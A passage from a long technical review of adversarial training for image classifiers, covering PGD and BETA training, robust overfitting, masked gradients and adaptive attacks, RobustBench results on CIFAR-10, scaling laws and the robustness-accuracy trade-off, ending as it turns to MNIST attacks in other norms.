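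On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. Their networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the batch. Standard networks use batch normalisation and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and so are not smooth. On those networks PGD training still performed better, and the group said that current theory could not explain why.

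Cevher tells students that the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 paper on training against several norms, had already noted that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, although the training still gives good measured robustness.

A likely reason is that PGD's random starts have some of the same effect as DDi. If successive searches find a and b about equally often, their steps add up. One step against each gradient changes both losses by −0.05 + 0.03, a net drop of 0.02. The worst-case loss rises after the first step and falls after the second, but over many updates it falls overall. The counterexample therefore refutes the proof that every update makes progress, but it gives little reason to expect training as a whole to fail.

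### A worst-case search that misses errors

The other counterexample concerns what the adversary maximises. The attacker wants to cause an error, but PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss as a surrogate. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error, even if another perturbation in the ball does.

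Three classes are enough to show it. Suppose the ball around a photograph of a cat contains these two points, and no other point has a higher loss than the one in the first row:

| Cat | Dog | Frog | Network's answer | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Cat (correct) | 1.08 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Dog (wrong) | 0.71 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but whether the network classifies a point correctly also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. An adversary who maximises the loss perfectly can therefore choose a point that the network classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. The network then passes the test, and during training the update uses the correctly classified point instead of the misclassified one.

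Robey and colleagues also constructed a complete classifier with this defect. It takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The starting point is (0, −1), where the first class is correct, and the adversary may move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. The loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The classifier is still correct there, but it gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.38, for a loss of 0.97. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier now wrongly picks the third class, yet the correct class has a probability of 0.40, so the loss is only 0.92. The loss is higher at the first point because moving straight up raises the scores of both wrong classes relative to the correct one, while moving diagonally raises only the third. The classifier is linear, so the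 defect doesn't come from the complicated loss surface of a deep network.

The ln 2 bound still holds for the surrogate, so a small ρ(θ) still limits the share of vulnerable images. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness is therefore too strong. In the cat example, the maximum loss is 1.08, which is above 0.693, so the bound allows for an error on that image. The reverse inference fails, because a high maximum loss doesn't mean that the network errs at the point where the loss is highest.

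The size of the gap depends on the number of classes, K. A correct answer must have a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss can't exceed ln K. A loss between ln 2 and ln K can come from either a correct answer or an error. For CIFAR-10 that range runs from 0.693 to 2.303. Robey and colleagues note that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the answer is still right, but this requires more and more classes. With two classes the range shrinks to a single value, so a search that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists, barring exact ties.

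Cross-entropy is also a weak objective for an attacker because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose a network has two classes and the correct one leads by 5 points. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.007. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves all the answers unchanged, but the lead becomes 100 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the loss shrinks with that probability, so a gradient-based attack gets almost no signal. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that some adversarial training schemes for text classifiers unintentionally produced extreme confidence levels that disrupted attacks in this way. The apparent gains in robustness were up to threefold, but an attacker could remove them by rescaling the network's outputs.

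Theorists also ask whether minimizing the defender's surrogate guarantees the minimum error rate. Standard surrogates have this property in ordinary classification. For the adversarial problem, Robey and colleagues report a dispute. Two groups, in 2020 and 2022, claimed that no convex surrogate has the property for linear models. Awasthi and colleagues challenged the claim in a 2021 paper and extended the analysis to other models.

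### The bilevel formulation and BETA

Robey and colleagues gave the attacker a different objective from the defender's. Write f_j(x) for the network's raw score for class j, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The negative margin for a wrong class j is that class's lead over the correct class:

$$M_j(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)$$

The network errs when some M_j is positive, so the attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class with the largest M_j. If that value is negative, no perturbation in S causes an error. Unlike the error itself, M_j changes smoothly enough for gradient methods, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate. In the cat example, the largest margin is ln(0.33/0.34), or about −0.03, at the first point and ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, at the second, so the attacker now picks the second point, where the network errs.

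The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The complete problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; M_j(x+\delta)$$

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another. It is also a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker no longer maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises.

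The ln 2 bound also holds for this formulation. If any perturbation fools the network on an image, δ* does, and the loss at δ* is at least 0.693. So the average loss at these perturbations, divided by 0.693, is also an upper limit on the share of vulnerable images. This limit can't be higher than the one from ρ(θ), because the loss at δ* can't exceed the maximum loss. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.71 under the new objective and 1.08 under the old one.

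To find δ*, the group devised the Best Targeted Attack (BETA):

1. Start a separate perturbation for every wrong class.
2. Use gradient steps to increase M_j for each class j, returning the perturbation to the ball and the valid pixel range after every step.
3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) then updates θ to lower the cross-entropy loss on the chosen image. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so a 10-step search needs about 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for PGD.

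Choosing a single perturbation brings back the problem of ties. In the linear example, moving diagonally to the left defeats the correct class by the same margin as moving to the right, and training against one is not guaranteed to help with the other. The paper's appendix contains a smoothed version that trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes and gives more weight to those with larger margins, so two tied perturbations would get equal weight, much as in DDi.

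BETA did well as a test of finished networks. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and compared it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. The robust accuracies differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster. On the strongest network, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. But APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time, matched or very slightly beat BETA on all nine. The result is therefore good evidence for attacking each wrong class separately, but weaker evidence for BETA's particular margin objective.

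The surrogate had a modest effect on measured robustness. A network that the group trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 45.91% under 40-step PGD and 43.64% under 10-step BETA. Some of that 2.3-point difference may arise because BETA runs nine searches per image and PGD runs one. At a later stage of the same network's training, BETA found fewer errors than PGD, with robust accuracy at 40.21% under BETA and 39.45% under PGD. The theorem that BETA cannot miss an error assumes a perfect search, which ten gradient steps do not provide.

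### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it later. Robust accuracy on test images, which is what matters, peaks just after the first reduction, then falls significantly as training continues. During this decline, the network is still getting better at the min-max problem on its training images.

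Robey and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and a budget of 8/255. For each kind of training they tested the network at its best point, which they selected using separate validation images, and again at the end. They used five attacks. Each attack can only reveal errors, so the lowest of the five accuracies is the best estimate:

| Training attack | Natural, best point | Natural, end | Robust, best point | Robust, end |
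|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 75.43% | 40.30% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 83.21% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

PGD training lost 4.2 points of robust accuracy between its best point and the end, while BETA-AT lost almost nothing. FGSM training failed, as it did in the MIT experiments, but the FGSM row shows that this network also reached about 40% robust accuracy at its best point before its robustness collapsed completely.

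Robey and colleagues took the BETA results as a sign that robust overfitting comes from the surrogate. The results fit that explanation, but BETA-AT also searches nine times per image, and its perturbations may differ from PGD's in other ways. The table doesn't include a network trained with PGD from nine random starts, which would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra searching.

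Stopping PGD training at its best point recovers most of the loss without extra computation. PGD training then trails 10-step BETA-AT by 0.7 points and the 20-step version by 1.6 points, but the 20-step version needs about 18 times as many gradient computations for its attacks as PGD training does. BETA-AT therefore mainly protects against training for too long.

### From training images to new ones

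Even at its best point in training, each network in the table fails on more than half of the attacked test images. Using better attacks during training has not fixed this. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues suggests that the cause is too few training images, because it limits what any training method can achieve with a given number of them. Better stopping rules can prevent robust overfitting, the decline in accuracy during a single run, but they don't remove that limit.

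With too few images, many different classifiers may fit the training set equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one is learned. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* emphasises that gradient descent is biased towards certain classifiers, and this bias may not match the threat model. For example, a linear classifier might be trained on two points, (3, 1) in one class and (−3, −1) in the other. With the usual logistic loss, gradient descent tends towards the boundary farthest from the points in ℓ2 distance, which has weights proportional to (3, 1). An ℓ∞ adversary can move either point to this boundary by changing each value by 2.5. A boundary with weights (1, 0) depends only on the first value, and reaching it takes a change of 3. Both boundaries classify the training points perfectly, but gradient descent tends towards the one that is weaker against this adversary.

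Adversarial training can even lower the robust accuracy it is meant to raise. Clarysse (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved this for high-dimensional linear classification with noiseless data. The same thing happened on standard image datasets with visible attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object. The gains on CIFAR-10 were against small ℓ∞ changes, so this result doesn't contradict them. But it does mean that training against the same threat model used in the test doesn't guarantee a better score.

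### When a saddle point exists

People often call the min-max objective a saddle-point problem. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair of strategies, one for the defender and one for the adversary, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If one exists, the result is the same whichever side commits first.

The min-max objective makes sense without a saddle point, because the defender always moves first. But a procedure in which each side keeps responding to the other's last move can settle only at a saddle point, and there may be none. Suppose the defender can use either of two classifiers on an image, and the adversary has two perturbations, a and b. Classifier 1 errs only on a, and classifier 2 errs only on b. Whichever side moves second can always win, so for any pair of choices the losing side will switch, and the procedure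 never settles.

The game has an equilibrium if both sides can choose at random. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier after the adversary has submitted the image. The error rate is then 1/2 whichever perturbation the adversary uses, so the coin lowers the defender's worst-case error rate from 1 to 1/2 without changing either classifier. An adversary who also chooses at random can guarantee an error rate of 1/2 against either classifier, so neither side can improve. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such an equilibrium for every zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side, but it doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their parameters have a continuous range.

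*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* studies linear models and proves that, in its setting, the game between classifier and adversary has an equilibrium without randomness. It also proves that every equilibrium gives the same robust classifier, which puts no weight on non-robust features, the ones an adversary can turn against it. The paper contrasts this result with training in which each side repeatedly makes its best response to the other.

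A single feature is enough to see the difference. Suppose its value is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.3. The classifier multiplies the feature by a weight w and predicts the class from the sign. If w is positive, the adversary shifts the values to −0.2 and 0.2, so the classifier gets both classes wrong. The defender's best response is a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the values to 0.4 and −0.4, and the defender returns to a positive weight, so the cycle can repeat forever.

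At the equilibrium, w is 0 and the adversary shifts both values to 0, so the feature carries no information and the defender has no reason to use it. When w = 0, every shift gives the same loss, so every perturbation is a worst case, as in Cevher's |θ| example. If the defender takes small gradient steps instead of making a full best response each time, w still crosses 0 repeatedly but stays close to it.

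## The CIFAR-10 record: robust accuracy and its price

Adversarial training is still used despite the gaps in its theory. Since 2017, researchers have tested about a hundred robust networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The scores show how well the min-max objective works under the conditions it assumes. The best robust accuracy has risen from 44% to just under 74%, though many claimed gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Robust networks also still make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks do.

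### What an attack can prove

An attack can prove that an image is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If an attack fools a network on 3,000 of 10,000 test images, the other 7,000 may all be robust, or the attack may have failed to find perturbations that would fool the network on some of them. The measured robust accuracy of 70% is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

Certified defences give a lower limit on robust accuracy. One method starts with the range of each pixel value, such as 92 to 108, and works out the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network. The computed ranges are usually wider than the values an attacker can produce, so the proof fails for many images that are robust. Training a network to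 keep the ranges narrow makes it much less accurate. RobustBench lists one verifiably robust network, published in 2020, which provably withstands every perturbation in the ball on 32.24% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the attacks missed at most 40 vulnerable images. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

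PGD works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 104, 105 and 106 all become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust, but an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by 8 levels can raise 105 to 113, which rounds to 128, so the value the network receives changes by 32 levels.

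Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found masked gradients in seven. Their attacks broke six completely and one partially. They attacked defences that use operations like rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many runs. The MIT group's PGD training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients.

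Adversarial training can also mask gradients by accident, as it did in the MIT networks trained on FGSM images. A better-known case is adversarial logit pairing, proposed by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in 2018, which penalises a network for giving different raw scores to an image and its attacked version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for more steps and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%. The training had made the loss around each image bumpy, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

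An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 most authors were trying to attack their own defences this way, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences whose authors had done so. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. RobustBench lists one such network at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One further run of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of a gradient-free one reduced this to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope of the loss from many nearby points, which reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same activation function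 to 0.16%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Good adaptive attacks take skill to design, and two groups that test the same network can get very different scores. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to give everyone the same strong test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all of them.

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, then halves them and returns to its best point so far when progress stalls.
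2. APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The standard version aims at one wrong class at a time.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It approximates the border between two classes by a flat surface, moves towards it and repeats.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It recolours randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error.

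The ratio in the second attack removes the problem of scale that weakens cross-entropy. Write f_(1) and f_(3) for the highest and third-highest raw scores. In its untargeted form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 20 gives −40/80, which is still −0.5.

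Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally claimed, often by more than 10 points. Four defences near the bottom of RobustBench have natural accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 2%.

RobustBench generally excludes networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, whose output involves randomness, or which run an optimisation loop while classifying. Its maintainers say such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also worry that people will design defences specifically to withstand AutoAttack, so they accept adaptive attacks from outsiders and publish the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

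*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the top entry, with 73.71%. The second column has mattered most for components that people add to an existing robust network. One such component, MeanSparse (2024), suppresses small variations in a network's activations around their mean. An earlier one inserts a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation.

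| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to raise its network's robust accuracy by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under an adapted attack each modified network scored below the original. BPDA was enough to show this for MeanSparse. For the neural ODE block, testers built adversarial images on the original network and transferred them to the modified one.

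In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench. Wang reported that a new final layer raised the network's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%, while natural accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The layer compares an image with typical examples of each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang expected masked gradients and so attacked the network through two substitutes, one of them the original classifier. To save computation, the test used a quarter of the images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB. The gain may be real, but it calls for caution because it comes from Wang's own test, and the earlier gains in the table lasted only until someone adapted the attack.

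### The 2017 network under newer attacks

The wide MIT network allows a test of the first-order conjecture on a full-size model. Mądry and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The four attacks in AutoAttack, with years of extra development, therefore found only about 180 more vulnerable images among 10,000, while defences with masked gradients lost almost all their robust accuracy.

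That is good support for the conjecture that no first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, because three of AutoAttack's four components are first-order attacks and could have refuted it. Missed maxima may not explain the whole difference of 1.8 points. APGD-DLR and FAB, like BETA, look for errors instead of the highest cross-entropy loss, and BETA's advantage over PGD was of a similar size.

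The conjecture leaves open whether attacks without gradients do better. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests this on fast-trained ResNet-18 networks with an average robust accuracy of 50.45%. Neither FAB nor the gradient-free Square Attack found an error that the two APGD attacks had missed. But Square Attack is a random search, so like PGD's random restarts it could miss rare maxima. Talluri reports that a later gradient attack, Margin Decomposition, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

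### Where the gains came from

After 2017, researchers kept the basic training procedure but changed the loss, enlarged the networks and, above all, added training images. TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, weighs errors on the original images against changes in the network's output under attack. The table lists some of these steps, with scores from RobustBench.

| Year | Main change | Natural accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
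|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss, same images | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs added | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | More photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2020 project also trained the same architecture without the extra photographs and got 57.14%, so the photographs added almost 9 points. The best network on the leaderboard that used neither extra photographs nor synthetic images reaches 58.09%. About half of the improvement since 2017 therefore came from better training on the original images, and the rest came with additional images.

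This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust generalisation. But synthetic images complicate that explanation, because the generators learn from CIFAR-10's own training photographs and so add no independent evidence about the distribution those photographs came from. For this reason, RobustBench doesn't count the synthetic images as extra data. If they still improve robust accuracy, earlier networks had not extracted all the information in the 50,000 photographs.

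Progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no RobustBench model newer than 2024.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted to know whether more computing power would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including

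$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is what remains when both are infinite. The values of B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Even for perfect images, the fits put E at about 0.5. In terms of accuracy, robustness levels off near 90%.

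The formulas implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The network that reached 73.71% used more computation, over 10²¹ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

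The group estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the present amount. That would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors 3,000 years. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that nobody improves the training method. Even so, scaling up the present method is clearly not a practical way to reach human performance.

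### When people get the images wrong

The levelling-off near 90% could have been an artefact of the formulas, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled them. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy averaged about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals.

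Assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The group concluded that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. But that figure is the human error rate, and the attack did not cause all of it, since the same people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the images they labelled.

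The group's stricter count of invalid images is lower, at 727, or 7.3% of the test set. They treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of them, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

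Goodfellow had defended the norm ball by arguing that a slightly altered photograph can keep its label. At 8/255, this is false for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images, so a classifier could score near 100% only by contradicting people about what is in some of the pictures. Preliminary results in the study suggest that training attacks also create invalid images, in which case the objective rewards the network for giving an answer that most people would reject.

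Earlier research suggests why such images attracted little notice at first. Images built to attack a robust network fool people more easily than images built to attack an ordinary one. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that look like noise, but a robust network withstands most of these, so a successful attack on it is more likely to change something that people see too.

The 90% human accuracy comes from three members of one research team, who classified images built to fool a network rather than people. Attacks aimed at people would presumably lower their accuracy further, just as networks do worse on images built against them than on transferred ones. Comparing 90% with the network's 73.71% therefore overstates the human advantage. The count of invalid images is less affected, because it depends only on whether an image within the ball still looks like its label.

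### The cost in natural accuracy

The wide MIT network lost about 8 points of natural accuracy to PGD training. Papers on robustness usually report only the accuracy that remains, so a reader can't tell how much was lost. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones, using published accuracies. The measure is a − r, where a is the robust network's natural accuracy and r is the ordinary network's.

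The choice of ordinary network makes a large difference. These are the results for the 98 robust networks in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test, whose natural accuracy averages 87.49%:

| Ordinary network used for comparison | Its natural accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the Papers with Code leaderboard | 99.50% | −12.01 points |
| Median of that leaderboard | 98.90% | −11.41 points |
| Same or similar architecture (96 networks) | 96.00% (median) | −7.59 points |
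| Same architecture only (41 networks) | 96.00% (median) | −7.92 points |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the first two also reflect weaker architectures. Its average loss of about 8 points matches the loss in the MIT experiment. Starting from 96% accuracy, a loss of that size triples the errors, from 4 in every 100 photographs to about 12. These errors also matter for security, because an attacker can submit a misclassified photograph without altering it.

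The ten most robust networks do better than the average, with a mean natural accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. The gap is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it averages 14 points between ordinary and robust networks of the same architecture.

Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary networks from many sources with different training recipes, and for 94 networks across the four tests he had to substitute a related architecture. The comparison may also understate how much accuracy the best robust networks lose, because many of them were trained on additional photographs or millions of synthetic images, which could have improved an ordinary network too.

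### The dispute over the trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy for some data distributions. Their construction has two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The many weak features, say 10,000, each average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation far larger than that.

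A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from one class's average to the other's, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

A better classifier can't avoid this trade-off. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of unaltered examples. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can err on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of these cases. The attack makes the strong and weak features disagree in about 95% of examples, and in those the weak features indicate the wrong label. The classifier's robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19%, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

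Real images seem to contain features like the weak ones. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, describe such "non-robust" features as imperceptible and unstable, yet useful for classifying new images. They trained face-recognition networks to rely on them by reversing the steps of adversarial training. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples but still recognised faces well. Ordinary training doesn't penalise the use of such features, while adversarial training loses whatever accuracy they provide.

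The work that introduced TRADES splits the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attacker perturbs them. Adding it to the natural error gives the robust error, which is 12.86% + 43.10% = 55.96% for the 2017 MIT network and 6.32% + 19.97% = 26.29% for the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Reducing natural error therefore lowers robust error unless boundary error rises by at least as much. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where it does. If two classes alternate along a line in stretches of length ε, a classifier that follows the pattern is always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong under attack. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time with or without the attack.

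Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while the perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 0.03. Giving every input the label of its nearest training image would therefore classify all the training images correctly under any permitted perturbation. Accuracy and robustness are thus compatible on those images, but the same rule does poorly on new photographs. The study leaves open whether any method can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new images from the same source.

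Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attributed the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the min-max objective. If 90% of people would call a photograph a cat, but only 60% would after a perturbation, an ideal model would report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The min-max objective penalises the model for reporting 0.6 and pushes it towards giving the same probability throughout the ball. The paper proposed instead comparing the model's output with the true probabilities at each perturbed point. The invalid images in the human study partly support this argument, since they are extreme cases of a label changing inside the ball.

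In practice, the new definition has not removed the trade-off. RobustBench lists one of the networks from that project with a natural accuracy of 89.01% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%. A 2021 network with the same architecture, trained on the same number of synthetic images, has 88.54% and 64.20%, so the newer network is about half a point better on natural accuracy and almost a point worse on robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one, has 1.5 points more natural accuracy than the top entry but 4 points less robust accuracy.

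Clean and robust accuracy have nevertheless risen together since 2017, by 6.5 and almost 30 points respectively in the top entry. Much of the early loss of clean accuracy evidently came from small datasets and networks rather than the task itself. How much of that loss remains is not yet known even for the top entry because, as Bunzel points out, no one has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture.

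## The MNIST network outside its norm ball

Every CIFAR-10 score in the ℓ∞ test on RobustBench assumes an attacker who changes no value by more than 8/255. Real attackers need not obey such a limit, and the MIT group's MNIST network shows how much measured robustness can depend on one. Within the network's norm ball (ε = 0.3), nearly four years of public attacks lowered its accuracy only to 88.00%. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same defence without the limit.

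### Background pixels and random lines

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they can submit:

- An attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations receives a starting point and must alter it so slightly that nobody can see the change.
- One limited to content-preserving perturbations also receives a starting point, but may make any change that leaves the content intact.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks real to a person.
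- A content-constrained input can be anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- An unconstrained attacker can submit anything at all.

They found no convincing real case of the first kind, but the second kind is common. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automated matching system, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. Someone who uploads a humiliating photograph has to keep the victim recognisable but doesn't have to hide the editing.

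On MNIST, the equivalent rule is that the digit must stay readable. The first attack preserved every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. It freely changed the remaining background pixels to cause misclassification. The network's robust accuracy under this attack was 0%.

The second attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit and tried again with a new line if the network still answered correctly. It used no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data. It took a median of 6 queries to find an error. If every line were equally likely to succeed, each would have roughly an 11% to 13% chance.

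Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail, since the MIT group had trained it only for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The failure is consistent with the guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee covers only a small part of what a plausible attacker could do. Raising ε would not fix this, because the background attack changes images so much that a ball large enough to contain the altered images would also contain real images of other digits. Even shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice, is a large perturbation for most images in any of the usual norms.

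### Why one ball does not cover another

For CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Changing a single value of an image by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget, but the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

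The tests below also use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values, and the ℓ0 measure, which is the number of values that change. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black MNIST pixels white, because √4 = 2, and an ℓ1 budget of 10 can turn ten white. An ℓ∞ ball that covered either change would need ε = 1 and would then contain every possible image.

### Attacks in other norms

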